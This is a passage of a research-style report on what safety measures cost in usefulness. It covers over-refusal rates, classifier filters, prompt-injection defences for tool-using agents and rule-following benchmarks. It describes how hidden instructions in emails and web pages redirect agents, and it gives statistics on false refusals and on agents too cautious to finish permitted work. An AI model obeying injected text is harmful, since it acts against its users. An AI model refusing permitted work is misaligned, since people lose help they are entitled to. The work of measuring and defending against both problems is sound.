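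Accuracy on answered questions could stay level because the model refused the questions it knew least about. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when they refused. On sensitive questions, the answers inferred from these probabilities scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models actually gave. The models apparently still had the relevant knowledge after training, even when they refused to answer. The method is reliable only for averages over many questions, because relabelling the options can change the result for a single question.

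Not every refusal in the study is clearly a mistake. Some prompts ask how an average person from a country would respond, which is a factual question, but others name no nationality, and a model might reasonably decline to give its own opinion on domestic violence. Refusals can still affect people whom the model could serve well. Of the 16 countries, models answered most accurately about Palestine but also refused the largest share of sensitive questions about it, 35.2%.

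### From test prompts to live traffic

Refusal rates on prompts constructed for benchmarks don't predict how often models refuse ordinary users' requests. OR-Bench-Hard consists entirely of borderline requests, and SSP-Bench favours questions on which models' responses differ. To estimate how much safety constraints reduce a model's everyday usefulness, developers need to measure how often it refuses real requests.

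Anthropic measured refusals in live use for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the filters increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for the successor. The newer system runs a check that needs little computing on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. This and other changes cut its computing needs to a fortieth of those of a filter that examines every exchange in full.

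These rates are far below those on the built test sets, but they measure something different. They count all refusals, including any that were correct, so the rate of false refusals is probably lower still. The filters also cover a narrow range of subjects, whereas OR-Bench covers ten. The rates include only the refusals that the filters add, not those that the model learned in training.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group. If 1% of requests come from biologists and the filter refuses only requests from that group, an overall rate of 0.05% means that it refuses 5% of their requests. Live traffic may understate the effect on them further, because people who expect a refusal can stop asking or move to another model.

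Computing overhead is separate from lost performance, though a developer bears both. Zhang and colleagues measured how this overhead depends on the design of the check. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, a separate filter model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes of memory per check, because it had to process the whole text again. Their probe reused work the main model had already done, and took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes however long the answer was. The probe also had a lower false refusal rate on XSTest, so checks that use less time and memory don't have to be less accurate.

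### When lost ability is the aim

Some safety measures are meant to make a model worse at something. In October 2026, *The Next Web* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, a relative loss of about 10%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

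If the test is used to measure how much the model would help a criminal, the 9.5-point drop is what the safety measure was meant to achieve, and a larger drop would have been a greater success. But security workers use many of the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does, so the drop makes the model less useful to them. We can't separate these two effects using the hacking score alone, because it depends on what the model can do and not on who is asking or why.

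Tests of permitted work make it easier to tell unwanted losses from intended ones. Moonshot had no reason to want worse performance on ordinary programming or on repairing a known flaw, so any loss there would be an unwanted side effect. Worse performance at attacking someone else's system would be the aim. Some tasks, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, serve both permitted and harmful purposes, and the developer has to decide which users should be able to do them.

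Filters allow more flexibility in that decision than removing training data does, because a developer can switch them off for some users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. On legitimate tasks in those fields, the difference between their scores would show how much the extra safeguards reduce performance, without the uncertainties of retraining or ablation. The reduction affects people who have the same legitimate needs as approved organisations but lack access to Mythos.

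## Agents with fixed plans, changing plans and rules to obey

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write answers. Its developer gives it tools, such as functions for reading a file, sending an email or paying a bill. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. Some results, such as web pages, emails and shared files, contain text from strangers, who can hide instructions in it. Developers add defences to stop the agent from following these instructions.

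These defences are constraints because they limit what the agent may read or do. Some block or delete text that looks like an instruction. Others restrict the agent to tools or steps chosen before it reads any outside text. But outside text also contains instructions that the agent needs, such as a notice on a checkout page that customers must log in first. The defences therefore hinder the agent on any task it can finish only by following such an instruction.

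### Plans made before the work begins

Researchers have mostly tested these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office and household tasks. In one task, the agent must pay the bill in a named file. It can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a payment above $500 may trigger a message that the bank has emailed a one-time password, so the agent has to open the inbox, a step the user never mentioned. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 3.17 applications, compared with 3.49 and 1.38 in AgentDojo.

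Three of the defences they tested depend on a plan or a choice of tools made at the start:

- **Tool Filter** selects the tools that the user's request seems to need and hides the rest.
- **CaMeL** turns the request into a program before the agent reads any outside text, then runs the program in a fixed order and controls where information can go.
- **DRIFT** also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it.

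All three defences had performed strongly on AgentDojo. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL and Tool Filter both kept utility (the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes) high there, and CaMeL also stopped almost every hidden instruction. The table gives utility on *AgentDyn* with no hidden instructions present, so every loss comes from the defence itself.

| Model | No defence | Tool Filter | CaMeL | DRIFT |
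|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 11.7% |

None of the 12 models in the full results completed any task with CaMeL. For GPT-4o, the relative price was 100% with CaMeL, 84% with Tool Filter and 44% with DRIFT.

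Fixing the plan early protects the agent because text it reads later can't change what it does, but it also stops the agent from learning from that text what to do next. Tool Filter, for instance, often hid the email tool from an agent that had been asked only to buy something, so the agent could not fetch the password. A defence that fixes the plan in advance therefore loses little task performance only where the plan never needs to change.

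Suppose a defence makes the agent fail every task that needs a change of plan but doesn't affect the others, and the undefended agent does equally well on both kinds. The relative drop in task success then equals the share of tasks that need a change of plan, which is 6 in 97, or about 6%, on AgentDojo and 100% on AgentDyn. Neither figure predicts the drop for a particular company, whose share of such tasks is probably somewhere in between.

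The total loss with CaMeL may still overstate the loss that a fixed plan makes unavoidable. A program written in advance can contain branches, such as one that checks the inbox if the bank asks for a password, and a better planner might foresee common cases like this. But it couldn't know in advance what a colleague's email says when the user has only asked the agent to follow the email's instructions.

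DRIFT's results vary more between models. It raised the scores of three models that did badly without it, perhaps because an initial plan kept them on track. Qwen3-235B rose from 14 completed tasks to 22, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Coder gained only one task each, which could be chance. GPT-5.1 fell from 37 tasks to one. Li and colleagues attribute DRIFT's losses in general to its dependence on the initial plan, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 lost so much more than GPT-4o. Three of the researchers behind *AgentDyn* also helped develop DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

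Other features of the benchmark contributed to the losses. Progent, a defence that updates the agent's permissions as it works, cut GPT-4o's utility from 53.3% to 6.7% even though it doesn't rely on a fixed plan. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. *AgentDyn* has an average of 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

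The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask when something unexpected came up. In real use, a defence could pause and let the user approve a new step, which would recover some of the lost tasks but take up the user's time.

### Filters on documents and in agents

The loss of utility from filters that look for hidden instructions also depends on the task, although these filters don't fix a plan. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 datasets in which a model answers a question about a text, summarises it or continues a piece of code. The table gives utility, here the quality of the answers from 0 to 1, for texts without hidden instructions.

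| Defence | SQuAD v2 (short passages) | MS MARCO (search results) | Passage Retrieval (long texts) | LCC (code) | Average of 13 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| PISanitizer | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| PromptArmor | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| PIGuard | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| PromptGuard | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
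| DataFilter | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| SecAlign++ | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| DataSentinel | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Attention-Tracker | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Six of the eight defences lose at most 4% on SQuAD v2. Someone who tested only short passages would see almost no difference between DataSentinel and PISanitizer, but on Passage Retrieval DataSentinel loses 92% and PISanitizer loses nothing. Text length alone doesn't explain the losses, since PromptGuard loses nothing on Passage Retrieval but almost half of its score on MS MARCO.

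PIGuard, PromptGuard, DataSentinel and Attention-Tracker are detectors. If one flags a text as containing a hidden instruction, the system returns a standard rejection instead of an answer. Their losses here come from false alarms, which users experience as false refusals.

Even the average over 13 datasets is a poor guide to the price for an agent. PIGuard's relative price is 3% on that average, but on *AgentDyn*, again with no hidden instructions, it cut GPT-4o's utility from 53.3% to 10.0%, a price of 81%. The models differ, since Geng and colleagues used a small Qwen model, but Li and colleagues' explanation fits the contrast. Documents to be summarised rarely contain instructions to the reader, so a filter can reject every text that does and lose little utility, whereas in *AgentDyn* some of these instructions are part of the task.

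A filter can also preserve utility because it does little. PromptGuard 2 left GPT-4o's utility on *AgentDyn* intact, at 60.0%, but the agent still carried out 27% of the hidden instructions, compared with 38% without a defence.

Geng and colleagues also ran all eight defences on both agent benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, but they report utility only for the four that aren't detectors. These scores come from runs that included hidden instructions. The prices were calculated for this report.

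| Defence | AgentDojo utility | Relative price | *AgentDyn* utility | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | | 0.56 | |
| PISanitizer | 0.63 | −21% | 0.43 | 23% |
| DataFilter | 0.68 | −31% | 0.25 | 55% |
| PromptArmor | 0.38 | 27% | 0.06 | 89% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.19 | 63% | 0.07 | 88% |

The undefended agent scores about the same on the two benchmarks and follows hidden instructions in 42% and 40% of cases. *AgentDyn* is therefore not much harder for an undefended agent under these conditions, yet each of the four defences lowers the score more on it. This is good evidence that the larger drops come from the kind of task rather than its general difficulty.

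The negative prices on AgentDojo arise because hidden instructions distract the undefended agent from the user's task, and a filter that removes them lets the agent finish the task more often. They don't show that filtering text makes an agent more capable. Scores from such runs combine the benefit of a defence with its price, so runs without hidden instructions measure the price more cleanly.

A weak baseline can also distort the measured effect of a safety constraint on an agent's performance. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist hidden instructions, completed 55% of the *AgentDyn* tasks, while the original model completed 10%. These runs contained no hidden instructions to resist, so the extra training must have made the model a better agent in other ways.

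### Success that counts only when it is safe

Many agents also have to obey explicit rules, such as asking for approval before deleting an email. An agent can complete a task and break a rule on the way, so a plain completion rate gives credit for work that the user may not want. Safety-gated success counts a task only if the agent completes it without a violation. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use websites, calls this measure completion under policy. For N tasks it is

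G = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_N s_N) / N

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ is 1 if it breaks no rule on that task and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with and without a guard, a safety check on its actions.

| | Completed safely | Completed with a violation | Not completed | Completion rate | Safety-gated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guard | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
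| With the guard | 60 | 5 | 35 | 65% | 60% |

The guard lowers the completion rate by 15 points and raises safety-gated success by 10 points. The agent has become more useful if any violation makes the result worthless, but if some of the violations were trivial, the user has lost useful work. Reporting only safety-gated success would hide that loss, because it combines the guard's harm and benefit in one number.

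Separate rates for completion and safety also don't determine how often an agent achieves both. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that control a simulated household robot under rules such as keeping liquids away from electronics. GPT-5.5 reached its goal in 67.8% of attempts and avoided violations in 67.3%. Given those rates, anywhere from 35.1% to 67.3% of attempts could have been both successful and safe; the actual share was 51.7%. Gemma-3-27B had the highest safety rate of the nine agents, 77.3%, but reached its goal in only 30.5% of attempts and did so safely in 15.6%. Agents that achieve little have fewer chances to do harm, so a high safety rate can reflect low ability.

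### Rule-bound tasks and longer tasks

Comparing tasks that have rules with tasks that don't might show how much the rules lower agents' success rates. Banerjee, Lan and Cao published data for such a comparison in *CRM-Agent-Bench* in October 2026. Their benchmark has 555 customer-service and business tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes company records. An agent succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to the task. In one run, the agent gave the right reply and called the right tools in the right order, but it charged the customer twice. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake.

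In 165 of the tasks, the checks include at least one prohibition, such as an action the agent must not take or a record it must not change. The other 390 have none. All 16 systems did worse on the tasks with prohibitions, by 8.8 to 20.0 percentage points. The average success rate was 66.8% with prohibitions and 82.1% without. The systems still obeyed all the prohibitions on 84.8 to 95.2% of the tasks that had them.

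The 15.3-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of obeying the prohibitions, because the two groups contain different tasks, and those with prohibitions may be harder for other reasons. Customer support, by far the hardest subject area, supplies 23% of all tasks but 32% of those with a forbidden action. Banerjee and colleagues warn that their rates don't establish a causal trade-off between safety and utility.

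The failures support this caution. Across all systems, 876 attempts at the rule-bound tasks failed, and in 644 of them the agent obeyed every prohibition but got something else wrong. Even if the violation was the only fault in the other 232, ignoring the prohibitions would raise average success only to 75.6%, still 6.5 points below the other tasks. The rules may have caused some of the 644 failures by making agents too cautious to finish permitted work, but others may be unrelated, and the data can't separate the two. High compliance is also ambiguous, because an agent may avoid a forbidden action simply by failing to act. Nemotron Super 3 had the best compliance, 95.2%, but ranked 14th of the 16 systems in overall success.

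*SENTINEL* has the same limitation when it compares short tasks with long ones. All the agents reached the goal, avoided violations and did both much more often on its 120 short tasks than on its 91 long ones. But longer tasks give any agent more chances to make a mistake, whether or not it has rules to obey. In *AgentDyn*, even without a defence, GPT-4o completed every two-step task but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps. To show that a safety method lowers task success more on longer tasks, a study would need to run the same agent with and without the method at each length.

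Zhan and colleagues did change the safety method in a smaller experiment. They let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 revise its plans up to three times, with one of two kinds of safety feedback. Formal checks that pointed to the exact violation improved success by 11.3% and safe success by 14.6%. Feedback from Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, improved them by 12.3% and 8.5%. The formal checks therefore led to about one point less success than the judge's feedback, but six points more safe success. The gains over the original agent are harder to interpret, because the revisions also gave it more chances to correct ordinary mistakes.

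### Rules stated earlier in the conversation

An agent can also break a rule because the user stated it long ago. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 103 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The conversation then moves to unrelated subjects such as Kyoto and modern architecture, and later the user asks the agent to resume the task. The user repeats the backup rule in the explicit version but mentions only the deletion in the implicit one. Each version also has a variant with a short history.

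Every run has one of five outcomes:

- **Safe completion:** the agent finishes the task and breaks no rule.
- **Unsafe completion:** it finishes the task but breaks the rule.
- **Safe non-completion:** it makes some safe progress, or stops for a safety reason, without finishing.
- **Unsafe attempt:** it breaks the rule and doesn't finish.
- **Execution failure:** it makes no useful progress and breaks no rule.

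A GHOST event ("governance hazard from overlooked safety constraints across turns") is a pair of runs in which the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule, and unsafely when it has to recall the rule from a long history. The rate of these events ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and was 11.5% for GPT-5.5. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed about 90% of tasks safely whether or not the user repeated the rule. With a long history, it completed 88.7% safely when the user repeated the rule and 76.3% when the user didn't. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show what happens in conversations that last for days.

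A benchmark that ignored the rule would have missed this failure. GPT-5.5 completed 89.7% of tasks, safely or unsafely, when the user repeated the rule and 88.7% when the user didn't. Repeating the rule lowered this total for only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 2.5 points.

Shen and colleagues also ran the same agents with and without a defence, which shows more directly how the defence affects task completion. The defence, STAR-Guard, records each rule when the user states it and adds it back to the prompt when a related task begins. It also checks every action before the agent carries it out. If a required step is missing, it performs that step or blocks the action. The table shows results for long histories in which the user didn't repeat the rule. Total completion is this report's sum of safe and unsafe completions.

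| Model | Safe completion, without → with STAR-Guard | Total completion, without → with STAR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% → 94.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% → 88.5% | 89.3% → 88.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% → 84.9% | 82.5% → 84.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.9% → 85.4% | 78.6% → 85.4% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 76.7% → 86.6% | 86.2% → 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.0% → 81.2% | 78.1% → 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% → 10.7% | 28.5% → 17.9% |

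For five of the seven models, the defence raised total completion as well as safety, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it made almost no difference. Part of the gain probably comes from STAR-Guard performing missing steps itself. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose safe completions tripled while its total completions fell by more than a third, as in the worked example above. The model could barely do the tasks even without the defence, when half of its runs were execution failures.

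Another reason the other models lose little task success is the kind of rule in these scenarios. Every rule requires one extra step, such as making a backup, before a sensitive action, and the agent always has a tool for that step. An agent that remembers the rule can obey it and still finish the task. If a rule had forbidden deleting the file at all, an agent that obeyed it would always have failed the task.

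## How an evaluation can measure the price better

Measuring the price of safety takes six steps, and their order matters. If the baseline is weak, for example, repeating the comparison many times makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error.

### Checking and tuning the baseline

The evaluator first trains the unconstrained baseline and checks that it breaks the constraint. If it doesn't, any performance gap between the baseline and the safe system comes from training, as it did in *CRAX* where the limits weren't binding. The check needs more than one algorithm, since unconstrained SAC exceeded a limit that PPO had stayed within. If several well-trained baselines all stay within the limit, the constraint probably doesn't reduce performance on that task, and the evaluator needs a tighter limit or a different task.

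Language models need the same check. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found that 11 of 22 models refused every request in one set of harmful prompts. An extra safeguard couldn't make any of those 11 models safer on that set, so a low price measured there would mean little.

The second step is to tune the baseline as carefully as the safe system, because a badly tuned baseline makes the price look too low. Weak baselines are common in machine learning. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed reported at least one result significantly worse than a value already published for the same method. This was less common on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, so safety benchmarks could help by keeping a record of the best unconstrained scores.

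Retuning a single setting greatly raised the reward of some safe methods in *CRAX*, and a baseline with a similarly poor setting could gain as much from retuning. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should try the same number of settings for both systems and keep the one with the highest reward for the baseline and the one with the highest reward within the limit for the safe system. The evaluator should then retrain both systems with new random seeds, because the best of many trial scores is partly luck.

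### Varying the limit and the task

A price measured at one limit depends on that limit, so the third step is to train at several limits and publish the whole curve of reward against violation cost. *SHAPO* (2026) does something similar on two navigation tasks, plotting reward against violation rate for several safe methods with and without its modification. It also shows how violations are distributed over episodes. Both the original and modified methods lowered average violations, but only the modified ones consistently reduced violations in the worst episodes.

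The curve can also reveal poor training. Suppose the safe system earns 60 at a limit of 15, 70 at a limit of 25 and 90 at a limit of 35. Choosing between the first and last policies with equal probability before each episode would earn 75 on average and meet the limit of 25 on average. At least 5 points of the loss at 25 must therefore come from training, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the best safe policy would earn. For a language model, the evaluator can draw a similar curve by changing the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer.

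The fourth step is to change one property of the task at a time. Harder versions of a task often differ from the original in several ways, so the evaluator can't tell which difference raised the price.

| Property | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Room to avoid hazards | The width of the gaps between hazards | The number of hazards and the distance to the goal |
| Number of constraints | How many parts of the robot must avoid the hazards | The robot, the hazards and the goal |
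| Length of the task | The number of similar steps | The violations allowed per step |
| Need to replan | Whether the user states a necessary step or the agent finds it in a document | The tools, the steps and the result |
| Closeness to harmful requests | How suspicious the wording of a harmless request is | The information that the user needs |

Task length needs particular care. If an episode doubles in length and the limit stays at 25 violations, the limit per step becomes twice as strict, so the evaluator is changing both length and strictness.

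Both the baseline and the safe system have to attempt every version of the task. Suppose the baseline's success rate falls from 80% to 60% when the agent needs to replan, and the safe system's falls from 76% to 48%. The safe system has lost 28 points, but 20 of them reflect a harder task, since the baseline lost 20 too. Replanning has raised the price, which is the gap between the two systems, from 4 points to 12.

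*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) applies a similar design to training data. It scores safety examples in advance by how strongly safety and usefulness are expected to conflict, sorts them into four groups and trains a separate model on each. MMLU performance fell more in the groups with higher predicted conflict. Four groups are few, but the experiment suggests that evaluators can predict where a price will appear and then test the prediction.

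### Measuring safety and capability together

The fifth step is to report success and safety for the same system on the same runs, and to give safety-gated success alongside the two separate rates. A low price is not a good result if the system has gained little safety. Yoon and colleagues plotted models' loss of helpfulness in each language against their gain in safety. Qwen3 seemed to lose less helpfulness in some languages than in English, but it had also gained less safety in those languages.

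In reinforcement learning, an evaluation should report violations during training as well as those of the final policy. Violations during training matter if a real robot does the learning. On *CRAX*'s humanoid speed-limit task, P3O finished within the limit of 25, but it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training.

Measures of safety can mislead when a model loses ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues studied models fine-tuned for a particular task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Earlier studies often chose the training settings arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first choose the settings by accuracy on the task, as a developer would, and then measure safety.

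One study trained four small models on tasks with checkable answers, using low-rank updates (LoRA) with four combinations of settings and five passes through the data. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the automatic judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. A safety method that only restored readable answers could appear to have prevented much of that harm.

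The result also depended on the choice of safety test. After training on mathematics problems, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. The researchers recommend checking that answers are coherent. They did this using perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model.

They also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after training to preserve the model's earlier safety training. They selected one version for accuracy and another for safety. The table shows the Llama model's results and the relative prices calculated from the published accuracies.

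| Training task | Price, version chosen for accuracy | Price, version chosen for safety | Harmful answers: LoRA / chosen for accuracy / chosen for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1% | 27% | 6.9% / 3.2% / 2.5% |
| Science10k (advanced science) | 6% | 9% | 3.6% / 6.7% / 3.3% |
| ARC (school science) | 0% | 3% | 6.5% / 5.2% / 1.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7.8% / 10.0% / 7.1% |

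Measuring both accuracy and safety reveals problems that either measurement alone would miss. On GSM8K, someone who looked only for the safest version would report a price of 27%, although another version had nearly the same rate of harmful answers and a price of 1%. On Science10k, the version chosen for accuracy lost 6% in accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA and was also less safe.

Accuracy on the training task doesn't show whether the model has lost other abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that perplexity is a narrow measure of general ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses a broader check, the average change in scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. It marks a rise in misalignment as possibly confounded if this average falls by more than 5 percentage points. A 12-point loss on one test and none on the others would lower the average by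 only 4 points and would not be marked, so it is useful that the paper also publishes the three scores separately.

### Enough runs and enough questions

The sixth step is to repeat the training often enough to distinguish the price from random variation between runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each of their eight easiest tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. These figures are averages across methods, tasks, and both reward and violation cost.

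A few runs can also look more reliable than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. The number of runs needed depends on the task. With ten runs, the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on the three hardest tasks to measure, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

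Measuring the price takes more runs than measuring a single score, because the price is the difference between two uncertain scores. If each score has an interval of 5% and the runs are independent, the difference has an interval of about 7%, which is too wide to distinguish a price of 6% from zero. Narrowing it to 3% would take about 56 runs of each system, if the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. This is feasible on fast simulators. For example, one run of PPO on the robot-arm task took Tomilin and colleagues 13 minutes.

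For language models, the choice of questions is another source of random variation in scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such tests, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often noise. In its reanalysis of a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't statistically significant.

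*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose a baseline answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and the safe model answers 78%. Treating the scores as independent gives a 2-point drop in score with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true drop could be zero. If the models differ on only 40 questions, with the baseline alone correct on 30 and the safe model alone correct on 10, the question-by-question comparison narrows the margin to about 1.2 points, which puts the drop above zero. This margin covers only the choice of questions, and a second safety-training run might produce a different drop.

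Failing to find a price is weaker evidence than showing that the price is small. For example, an interval from −4 to 5 points includes zero but also allows a substantial loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets the largest difference that counts as negligible before testing, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check that the method doesn't find one. An evaluator who wants to report "no price" should do both.

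### Item response theory

Even a precise comparison can miss the price if the questions are too easy. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how well each question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a system passes a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of passing changes around that point.

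Suppose safety training lowers a model's ability from 1.0 to 0.5. On a question with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 and a difficulty of −2, the chance of a correct answer (P) falls from 98.9% to 97.7%. On a question with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0.75, it falls from 59% to 41%. The same loss of ability produces a measured price about 15 times as large, in percentage points, on the second question. An evaluator can find the more useful questions by calculating a²P(1 − P), the information that a question provides about a system at a given ability.

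Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted this model to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers. A language model passed a question if it gave the response the benchmark rewarded, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. They removed questions that had no usable answers, that every model passed, or that every model failed, leaving 5,067 of 5,255. Among the remaining questions, discrimination still varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

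On several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to approximate its full score, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost. With tests that short, a developer could afford to measure a model at many levels of strictness.

The method could also detect differences in safety that ordinary scores don't show. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a set of 1,000 harmful prompts, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two systems with similar scores may therefore differ in safety, which would make it unfair to compare their performance. The highest estimates are fragile, though, because a model that scored 99.9% gave only one unsafe answer.

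Item response theory would miss the price of safety constraints if evaluators confused a question's difficulty with its conflict with those constraints. A hard mathematics problem distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones but never requires a harmful answer. "How do I kill a Python process?" is easy for any capable model, yet a safe model may refuse it. Removing questions on which all models behave alike could hide more of the price. If every model in the sample has had safety training and refuses the same harmless question, evaluators would discard it as uninformative, although a model without safety constraints might have answered it.

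Using a single ability score can also hide false refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. An evaluator who combined these tests and kept only the questions that best tracked the overall score could discard the questions that reveal false refusals.

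A more direct tool is differential item functioning, which compares how two groups of equal estimated ability do on each question. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare OpenAI and Anthropic models on 398 harmful requests. The two companies' models differed on 13 requests when matched on one overall ability score, but on only one when matched separately on direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text.

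To study how much a safety method reduces performance, the two groups would be models with and without the method. Questions on which models with the method did worse than equally able models without it would show where the method interferes. But matching on ability would hide a loss that affected every question equally, so the evaluator would still need the overall difference in scores between the groups. The comparison needs many models. Stewart and colleagues had 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and they caution that even these groups may be too small.

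### Weighting by share of use

A serious objection to choosing tasks on which safety and performance conflict is that it overstates the price for most users. A company whose customers mainly summarise documents has little reason to care how a defence performs on a benchmark where every task requires a change of plan. If evaluators keep only the questions with the largest losses, they will find a large price for almost any safety method.

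The objection is right about any single number taken from such tests. The remedy is to measure the price separately for each kind of use and then weight it by how common that use is. Suppose safety and performance rarely conflict in 95% of a system's use, where the loss is 0.5%, and often conflict in the other 5%, where the loss is 20%. If the baseline does equally well on both, the overall price is

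0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.475% + 1% = 1.475%

A developer deciding whether to add the safety method to the whole product needs the 1.475% figure, because it gives the total loss to weigh against the harm prevented. It is also better for predicting how much value a competitor without the method could offer customers as a whole.

People who do the affected work, such as security researchers, may reasonably choose another product if they lose 20% of the system's usefulness, however small the average loss is. The developer also needs the 20% figure to decide whether to offer approved users a less restricted version, and where to improve the method. The affected 5% of use accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss, so halving the loss there would lower the average from 1.475% to 0.975%. Removing the loss from all other use would lower it only to 1%.

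The average alone can't guide these decisions, because a method that reduced performance by 1.475% on every task would have the same average. The average also depends on how often conflicts arise in a customer's work. If they arise in 30% of a company's work, the same two losses average 6.35%. Publishing the separate losses lets each customer apply its own weights, including extra weight for work where failure does more damage.

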